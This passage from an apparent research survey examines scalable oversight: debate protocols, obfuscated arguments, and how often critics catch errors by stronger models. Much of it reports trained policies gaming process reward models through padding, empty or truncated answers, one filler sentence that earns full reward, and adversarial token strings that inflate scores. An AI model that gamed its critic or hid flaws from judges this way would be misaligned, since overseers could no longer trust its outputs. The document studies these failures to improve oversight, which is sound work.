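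The ordinary product rule is safer than the minimum, but it gives long correct proofs low scores. If the critic gives each step 99%, a correct proof scores 0.90 with 10 steps, 0.37 with 100 and 0.05 with 300. A developer who accepts only solutions that score at least 0.5 would then reject every proof longer than 68 steps. Training on the product would also encourage a policy to merge its steps. Rewriting 100 steps as 10 larger ones would raise the score from 0.37 to 0.90 if the critic still gave each step 99%, although the proof would be no sounder and probably harder to check.

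The critic would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step to give a correct 100-step proof a 90% chance of being correct. The human judges of Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments had a similar difficulty. The honest arguments had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

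### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything out

One response is to ban steps that are too large to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater who proposes an answer to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, while the judge needs far less.

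Human judgments can be uncertain, so one version of the protocol works with probabilities. In this version, as restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), debater A claims that a long procedure of steps with yes-or-no results would probably end in "yes", and debater B disputes this.

1. A states the probability that the next step's result is "yes", given the earlier results it depends on.
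2. A and B each contribute a random number. Together these decide the result according to A's probability, so neither debater can steer it.
3. B either lets the debate continue or stops it by disputing A's probability.
4. If B stops it, the judge samples human judgments on that one step. A loses if the stated probability is too far off, and otherwise B loses.
5. If B never stops it, the judge accepts the result of the last step.

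A assigns the probabilities here, and B picks the step that the judge examines. An honest A or an honest B can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Every step is written out and small enough to check, so B doesn't have to search for a hidden flaw.

The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with *K*, which measures how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer. The number can be very large. With *K* = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step. The proof behind that figure wasn't designed to minimize it, so a practical system might need far fewer.

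The length of the argument is a greater obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. A policy that reasons with concepts its overseers lack would have to translate all of its reasoning into such steps. Debate was originally meant to avoid writing out the whole argument by expanding only the disputed parts, but this also makes obfuscation possible.

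### Prover-estimator debate: bet on the errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the selective expansion but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only says how likely the claims are to be true. The protocol dates from 2025, and the 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem.

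1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the main claim is true. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
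5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice presents a 100-step argument with one false step, and neither she nor Bob knows which step it is. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be right. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. As far as she can tell, 99% is a fair estimate for any step, so she also gains nothing on average by betting against it, and Bob wins without locating the error.

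The soundness half of the theorem is that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward close to what her rate of correct answers would earn, using a bounded multiple of her computation. The completeness half is that an honest Alice can guarantee a certain level of reward against any Bob, as long as she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable.

### What stability requires

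An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. Suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the error in the conclusion is then at most ρ × ε, however the subclaim errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, and Alice can catch that error.

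A proof that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100. Bob can deny its true conclusion by claiming that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then gives every step a 99% probability of being correct, which is off by only one percentage point. An honest Bob gives the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument.

The effect on the rewards is easy to work out for a debate with a single split into 100 steps, where Alice can win at most 1 in the last round. Developers choose the value of ρ that the protocol allows for, and the stakes rise by that factor each round.

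- **If they choose 4**, an honest Alice should earn 1/4², or 0.0625. But a dishonest Bob can hold her to 0.01 by claiming that one unknown step is wrong, so lying pays for Bob.
- **If they choose 100**, the same lie costs Bob more than it gains him. But an honest Alice facing an honest Bob now earns only 1/100², or 0.0001, which would be hard to detect in the noise of training.

Stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but he can also defeat some true ones, so Alice may be unable to win with a correct answer.

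Splitting the proof into smaller pieces doesn't avoid the need for many debates. If Alice divides a 128-step proof in half seven times, each split has a ρ of 2, and 2⁷ is 128. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate, training would then need on the order of 128 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than picking steps at random. The protocol saves work only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. The number of subclaims must also be small, because the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with it. With ten subclaims per round, the bound includes a factor of about 10 billion.

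The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so Alice can still win some debates with wrong answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using a procedure that requires the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. A more basic problem for a critic weaker than the policy is that Bob, in the proof, can use Alice's own abilities as often as he needs to. Another copy of the policy could play Bob, but a small frozen critic has no such access, and the theorem does not cover it.

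### Little evidence from trained models

It is unclear how often trained models write obfuscated arguments. The main direct evidence is still the 2020 work with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in those debaters' arguments, but they suspected that machine learning models might be better than people at obfuscating.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate about reading-comprehension questions. Neither role learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed from the original model. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. These results show that the protocol is hard to train, but Guan and Hou kept the debates short and didn't measure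 obfuscation, so we can't tell whether the protocol would stop an obfuscated argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained more capable debaters, but they measured only whether the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, not whether anyone could have located the errors the judge missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds research on debate, treats the question as open. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to build a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could win with obfuscated arguments. Yet *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls these arguments the main way one of its central claims could fail. The claim is that debate would reach the same result as a full examination of the argument.

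To establish that some arguments have a flaw no one can locate, an experiment would have to show that the policy can determine that its conclusion is wrong but can't locate the faulty step, even with ample computation. Counting the errors that a critic misses wouldn't be enough, because that count also includes blind spots.

### Are mathematical proofs stable enough?

A proof in which every step must hold is the least stable kind of argument, but real proofs may survive some errors. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians later corrected because the overall plan was robust enough. If most errors can be repaired, a theorem is much more likely to be true than its written proof is to be flawless. Suppose each of 100 steps independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, and only one error in ten is fatal. The proof then has about a 37% chance of being flawless,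 but about a 90% chance of having no fatal error.

This would help a critic that judges whether the theorem is true, but not a step-level critic, which has to fail any proof with a wrong step. The evidence also comes from mathematicians who were trying to be right, whereas a policy trained against a critic may learn to make whichever errors the critic misses, including fatal ones. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

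A policy could make its answers more stable by deriving them in several ways. If a 100-step derivation has a 37% chance of being flawless, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of five independent derivations is flawless. But if all five rely on the same false lemma, the extra derivations add nothing. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an open problem, because pieces of evidence from an AI system can look independent when they come from the same source.

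Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each subclaim. They suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and keeping prover-estimator debate for less exact claims. A checked proof has no steps that are only 99% likely to be right, so doubt doesn't build up as the proof gets longer. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, and a mistake there would make the whole proof irrelevant. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point of this kind, such as an early restatement of the problem on which everything else depends.

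## How often critics catch the errors of stronger reasoners

Ordinary errors are easier to study than obfuscated ones because people can locate them. In the simplest experiment, researchers give the same critic finished solutions from models of different strengths and count how many wrong solutions it accepts. The models are not trained against the critic, so the results apply to the errors a policy makes before such training begins.

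### Fifteen models grade each other

Zhou, Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind in *Variation in Verification*. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics (2,347 problems), one on college-level knowledge (1,196) and three on reasoning in natural language (901). Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A verifier then read a problem and one solution, without the answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before judging the whole solution correct or incorrect, but it didn't have to locate any error.

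Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, while weak models also fail on easy ones, so comparing all their errors would confuse the generator's strength with the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. They randomly drew one wrong solution per problem from each generator and averaged the results over eight such draws.

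On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as the verifier, but it is the better solver. It solved about 60% of one group of hard problems, compared with about 40% for Qwen2.5-72B.

In all three subject areas, nearly all the verifiers rejected fewer errors as the generators got stronger. The pattern held when Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt, used verifiers that reason at length, or used a model with 235 billion parameters. Verifiers also accepted correct solutions slightly more often when a stronger model had written them. Both trends would appear if verifiers partly judged solutions by their presentation.

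### Why the errors of strong models pass

One example is an easy probability problem. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime, which covers 25 of the 36 outcomes, or if both pick 2, which adds one more, so the answer is 26/36.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then also counted the odd sums and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out the right answer and rejected the solution. On the same problem, GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. Its later steps all followed from that omission. Although Qwen2.5-72B had solved the problem when judging Llama's solution, this time it followed GPT-4o's reasoning and accepted the wrong answer.

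The example fits the pattern that stronger generators make fewer surface errors. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having another model check wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers. A more direct test would compare how often critics reject wrong solutions with and without surface errors.

Some models also check their own work before a verifier sees it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its work removes some of the errors that a similar verifier would catch, so the remaining errors are harder for that verifier to catch. Self-checking may explain less of the 17% figure, because Zhou and colleagues switched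 off Qwen3-32B's long reasoning when they ran it as a generator.

Part of the 83% could be due to similarity between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, which come from the same developer, rather than the generator's strength. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. But GPT-4o, from a different developer, also caught a smaller share of errors as generators got stronger.

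Mistakes in the answer keys may also explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. If a key is wrong, a correct solution is counted as an error, and the verifier is right to accept it. Limiting the test to problems that every model sometimes "fails" would make such cases more common. Even so, if the verifier were equally good at catching both models' real errors, about three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers to lower the rejection rate from 68% to 17%.

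### Stronger verifiers help little on the hardest problems

An obvious remedy is a better verifier. Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the generators solved them and measured each verifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing scores 50%.

On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers improved steadily as their own problem-solving ability increased. Balanced accuracy leveled off at around 65% on mathematics problems that the generators solved only 10–30% of the time, and it barely improved in the other two subject areas. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even their best verifiers weren't good enough at solving these problems. If so, verifiers that can solve them reliably might do better.

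Hard problems mainly made verifiers reject more correct solutions. The ball problem was in the hardest group, with an average solve rate of 7.5%. GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to it because it calculated the answer as 1/5 instead of 1/3. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own attempt to solve the problem. The share of wrong solutions that verifiers rejected did not change consistently with difficulty, except that the two long-reasoning verifiers caught more errors on easier problems.

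Solving ability doesn't fully determine checking ability. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers on those problems differed by about 10 points.

### A larger share of errors, a smaller share of answers

A verifier that misses 83% of a model's errors may still have a low accepted-error rate. The table combines the two measured rejection rates with assumed solve rates, and it assumes that the verifier accepts every correct solution.

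| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Stronger model, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are correct (assumed) | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Missed share of errors | 32% | 83% | 83% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all solutions | 16% | 8% | 25% |
| Accepted solutions that are wrong | 24% | 8% | 26% |

When the stronger model solves 90% of problems, the critic misses more than twice the share of errors it misses with the weaker model, but the accepted-error rate is half as high. The stronger model has to solve about 81% of problems to match the weaker model's accepted-error rate of 16%. If people give it harder problems and its solve rate falls to 70%, more errors get through than with the weaker model.

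The accepted-error rate matters more to users, but the share of errors the verifier misses is more useful for training because it shows how much the verifier can still correct. The verifier would reject 34 of every 100 solutions by the weaker model, but fewer than 2 of every 100 by the stronger model if that model solves 90% of problems. Five-sixths of the stronger model's errors would earn the same reward as correct solutions.

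In the experiments, stronger generators usually remained more accurate after filtering. On one group of mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference fell to 2.5 points. For most pairs of models, filtering closed 30–50% of the gap.

### Benchmarks that test where the error is

Both Zhou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, which can hide a lot of bad reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by 12 models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. A step-level critic that correctly rejected these solutions would look too strict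 in a test based on final answers.

ProcessBench tests whether a critic approves correct solutions and identifies the first error in incorrect ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on the two groups, so it is low if either accuracy is low. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) points out that a critic can fail on an incorrect solution either by approving it or by flagging a step other than the first error. The second kind of failure still rejects the solution, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the critic approves a large share of incorrect solutions.

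OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in the original tests, compared with 56.5 for the best PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B later reached 78.3. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) includes a comparison in which a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model still had the best overall result.

ProcessBench probably leaves out some of the errors that matter most for oversight. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the verdict, and discarded about 30% of solutions overall. Errors that experts can't agree on, including obfuscated ones, would rarely make it into the benchmark.

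For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add specific kinds of flaws, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition, to correct solutions. The best of the 25 models they tested scored 68.8, against 83.8 for people. Inserting errors lets researchers test each kind separately, but the errors may not resemble those a strong policy makes. Han argues that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make, so researchers should test it on that generator's errors.

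Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues) tests critics on natural errors in olympiad solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts labeled 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. GPT-5 scored highest at finding the first error, with 69.7, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, less than half its ProcessBench score. The solutions came from stronger models than those in ProcessBench, but the problems were also harder and the grading stricter, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the stronger models.

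Pandit and colleagues also compared the three models as critics of each author's solutions. All three caught the largest share of wrong steps in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. This agrees with the main result of Zhou and colleagues. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more entirely correct solutions. The comparison is also less controlled, because the errors of different authors may come from different problems.

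### Scores from 2026

Newer benchmarks use harder mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 proofs by language models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. The first slip in a proof is often not the error that makes it fail.

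The table shows results from July 2026 for five of the 11 critics. The last column counts a rejection only if the critic's explanation also agreed with the experts'.

| Critic | Score at writing doctoral-level proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 48.9 | 79% | 73% | 55% |
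| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0 | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 96% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2 | 95% | 39% | 32% |

When GPT-5.5 rejected invalid proofs, it gave an inadequate reason about a quarter of the time. A test that scores only whole-solution verdicts would count these rejections as full successes. Used as step-level rewards, they could penalize a sound step instead of the faulty one.

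Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were equally good at writing doctoral-level proofs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected almost twice as many invalid ones. It also rejected many more valid ones, so much of the difference is probably due to strictness. A developer might be able to change how strict a critic is without improving its mathematical ability.

On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both proof writing and verification, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs too, so the correlation between proof writing and the overall verification score was only 0.21. A critic that can't write such proofs is therefore likely to miss more errors than one that can, even if their overall scores are similar.

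These rejection rates come from a filtered sample of proofs. Kong and colleagues had a 35-billion-parameter model judge each proof several times, and kept the proofs that drew conflicting verdicts. This removed errors that were easy to catch. It probably also removed wrong proofs that the model accepted every time, which would be the clearest examples of its blind spots. The rates also combine proofs by several models, so they don't show whether critics miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the proof.

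### Errors a critic could have caught

A critic may miss an error because it lacks the ability to find it, or because it didn't look in the right way. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that many misses had the second cause. They had four smaller open models and two frontier models judge olympiad proofs that people had already graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted about 13 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than the frontier models did, but the two groups wrongly rejected similar shares of correct proofs.

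When the smaller models missed an error, they often repeated the flawed argument as if it were sound, or supplied a missing justification themselves and credited the proof with it. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would prevent this. One prompt told the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair wasn't trivial. With at least one of a set of 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120b found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs.

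That figure overstates how well such a critic would work in practice. The agent developed the prompts on those same 140 proofs, and some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. A more balanced set of prompts accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks approved it. On one benchmark, this set raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as the frontier models' accuracy.

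Repeating the same check helps less reliably. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over many quick judgments barely improved gpt-oss-20b, while letting it reason longer raised its step-level score from 59.7 to 70.9. Kong and colleagues had more success with a stricter rule. Their trained critic checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if it passed every time. This raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted by only 2 points. Under a majority vote, a proof would be accepted if only one check found an error, even if that error was real.

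No generator in these tests was trained against its verifier. A policy trained against a critic that uses a single prompt could learn to make the errors the critic misses with that prompt, even if it would catch them with another.

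## What policies learn when a step-level critic is the training reward

The tests on finished solutions did not involve training. In the studies below, the reward is the score from a frozen critic, one whose weights don't change while the policy trains. Small policies learned to exploit critics at least as large as themselves, sometimes within 100 updates.

### One small policy, two critics

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. They used GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward and tracked final-answer accuracy separately. In one run, the PRM was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. In the other, it was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is designed to detect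 the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

With the Skywork critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. With the Qwen critic, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy now gave the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

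Every response fails and the critic accepts them all, so the missed share and the accepted-error rate, as defined earlier, are both 100% here. But it is debatable whether the Qwen critic made a mistake, because it checks only for wrong steps and the sentence contains none. The problem is that the reward never required an answer. A far more capable critic given the same task would also have given the sentence the maximum score.

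Another test by Tiwari and colleagues fits this explanation. When they deleted the question and left only the solution, the Qwen critic's score fell by just 0.07 on average. When they changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched, it fell by 0.85. So the critic penalizes a solution that contradicts the question far more than one with no question at all.

### How much of the gain was style

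The Skywork run is harder to interpret because the policy did attempt the problems. To find out what the critic was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to new problems, rephrased them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

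Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The paper attributes this part to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy hardly changed, so this doesn't show that the reasoning improved. The remainder may come from content that resembles serious mathematics but isn't correct.

The 43% would be more secure if the untrained policy's solutions had also been rephrased, to show how much any rewording lowers the score. A separate test suggests that the effect is small, since rephrasing ordinary solutions changed a larger Skywork critic's scores by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller critic behaves the same way, style affects its scores mainly on the unusual solutions that training produced, and a test on ordinary solutions would have missed this.

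### Passing one attack and failing another

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of wrong solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork critic's average score on eight wrong solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised its scores on eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The Qwen critic's average score fell instead, from 0.66 to 0.44.

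Yet the Qwen critic was the one the policy exploited completely. The search could add text to a wrong solution but had to leave the wrong step in place, where it would still lower the minimum score. The policy was free to leave that step out, and it did. A developer who relied on the token search would have wrongly judged the Qwen critic to be safer.

### Was the policy too weak to learn anything better?

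A policy that solves at most 4% of its training problems produces very few correct solutions for the reward to favor. When every solution in a GRPO group is wrong, training reinforces whichever one the critic scores highest. On this view, the results of these runs are due to the problems being too hard, and they provide little evidence about critics.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same policy on easier mathematics. Before training, the policy found at least one correct solution for 54% of the prompts in their MATH training set. They again used the Qwen critic, but this time multiplied its step scores together.

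| Reward | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen critic | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct final answer, with the Qwen critic only when every solution in the group is wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% |

Correct solutions were now common, yet training on the critic's reward still greatly reduced accuracy, so hard problems can't fully explain the drop. They may explain part of it, because accuracy stayed well above zero this time. The policy's ability may also matter, since a policy with 7 billion parameters lost less than a point on either benchmark.

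The more accurate critic was not a safer reward in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment. The small policy scored 14.2% on MATH-500 when trained with the Qwen critic and 36.2% when trained with Math-Shepherd, an older and weaker PRM.

Math-Shepherd was also useful as a second critic. In one comparison, the policy trained on the Qwen critic's scores averaged 0.51 from that critic but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. A policy trained with *VeriGate*, which uses the Qwen critic only when every answer in a group is wrong, averaged 0.20 from the Qwen critic and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Both policies got under 2% of answers right, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. A wide gap between two critics' scores can therefore reveal an exploit without an answer key, provided the exploit doesn't work on both.

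### Rules that reward padding or stopping early

How training combines the step scores affects which exploit increases the reward. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this made training collapse almost immediately. Their 7-billion-parameter critic was trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

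Suppose a failed solution has three planning steps followed by three wrong working steps, and the critic can give negative scores. (The numbers are illustrative and leave out the comparison with other solutions.)

| Step | Critic's score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Plan 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Plan 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Work 1 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
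| Work 2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Work 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, training on a failed solution makes its early planning steps more likely and its working steps less likely. Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem. To fix this, they credited each step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gave later steps no credit. With this rule, training on the critic's scores matched the results of rewarding correct answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

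The minimum rule still rewards stopping early. A response that ends after the plan has a minimum of 0.9, far above the full attempt's −0.5, so training will reinforce it if the policy ever produces one. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies shrink their responses to one step or none.

Averaging has the opposite weakness. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.70. Padding the solution with four confident "checking" steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to about 0.83, while the minimum stays at 0.1. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched for edits that make a correct grade-school solution wrong but raise its score. Against the Qwen critic, padding produced 44 such edits under averaging, with gains of up to 0.29, but only one under the minimum.

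They also prove that a developer can't infer how severe the worst remaining exploit is from the share of exploit types already repaired. In a simulation with 576 types, repairing 96% of them left one that was 62% as severe as the original worst. This matters for training because a policy needs only one exploit it can reach.

Critics also differ in their weaknesses. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited about 4,700 solutions in ways that should not have affected their scores. With the Qwen critic, adding redundant steps raised the score by more than a tenth in 48% of cases. Math-Shepherd was more sensitive to the order of the steps, and rearranging them raised the score by more than a tenth in 33% of cases.

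### Same solutions, different labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain where these differences between critics come from. It describes two critics built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same set of solutions. One, sPRM, learned from human labels. The other, uPRM, learned without human labels to place the first error where the original model found it most plausible after reading roughly 13 solutions together.

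They then trained three policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Cheng and colleagues' approach. Under sPRM, all three ended up giving empty or nearly empty responses, which the critic scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, began doing this around iteration 30.

Under uPRM, the same policy did not exploit the reward until about iteration 100, when it learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2*n* − 7| = 3, it set up the two cases, solved neither and received a reward of 0.99. The two policies that specialize in mathematics finished all 532 iterations with no sign of exploitation. On MATH-500, they did better than the same models trained on correct final answers. The larger scored 82.9% against 80.1%, and the smaller scored 73.5% against 70.0%.

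The critics differed in both their labels and the method of learning from them. To separate these effects, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third critic on uPRM's labels with sPRM's method. With this critic as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B stopped giving empty responses and instead wrote the complete solution as one long step. The researchers conclude that the type of exploit depends mainly on the labels.

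The experiment supports this for the empty responses, which disappeared when only the labels changed. But it didn't reproduce uPRM's own exploit, because a complete solution in one step is quite different from an opening step with nothing after it, so the training method may matter too. The one-step solution is less harmful because the policy still writes out a full solution, but it removes the step boundaries that make process supervision useful.

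Greater accuracy at finding errors doesn't explain uPRM's advantage, since uPRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the best PRM in the benchmark's original tests. Gadetsky and colleagues also leave open why human labels led to a critic that rewards blank responses.

Cheng and colleagues got their best model by also rewarding correct final answers on 10% of the problems. Gadetsky and colleagues tried this safeguard too, but found that it did not reliably delay exploitation of the critic. With sPRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy started exploiting the critic sooner when they added the answer checks.

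### A critic that beat the answer key

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *ScalePRM* with a generative critic, one that explains its judgments. The critic has 14 billion parameters and learned from another model's majority votes on each step, without human labels or known answers. They used its final verdict on each solution to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The trained policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on correct final answers. A policy trained with a version of the critic that gave no explanations averaged 44.1%. The margin is modest, and amounts to one extra problem on each of the two AIME tests. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the critic's verdicts carried useful information.

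Rahman and colleagues report that policies exploited the critic by appending solved problems to their responses, or by inflating or reducing the number of steps. The researchers added format rules that gave a response no reward unless it contained exactly one final answer and no text after it. This suggests that simple checks can stop some of the cruder exploits, but they wouldn't catch a plausible wrong step in a well-formatted solution.

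### Comparing mistakes when true quality is known

The mathematics runs measured correctness only by final answers, so they can't show exactly how far step quality fell. Arunkumar and colleagues could compute true quality in their access-control task. It fell from 0.731 to 0.667 under a verifier that let the policy pad its explanations. With an exact reward, the same starting policy reached an average of 0.871. Quality was therefore about 0.20 lower with the flawed verifier than with the exact reward, a gap about three times as large as the 0.064 drop from the starting policy. A developer who measured only that drop would have underestimated the harm.

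To predict such damage before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often, given two explanations, it gives the higher score to the one with lower true quality. A tie counts as half an error. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. The table compares three of the flawed verifiers with the exact reward. An update carries no signal when every explanation in a group gets the same score.

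| Verifier | Selection error | Usual direction | Updates with a signal | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 84–93% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time, at random | 0.31 | Too low | 100% | 0.64 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision, ignores extras | 0.21 | Too high | 55–66% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks that the explanation cites the relevant features, ignores extras | 0.13 | Too high | 50% | 0.69 |

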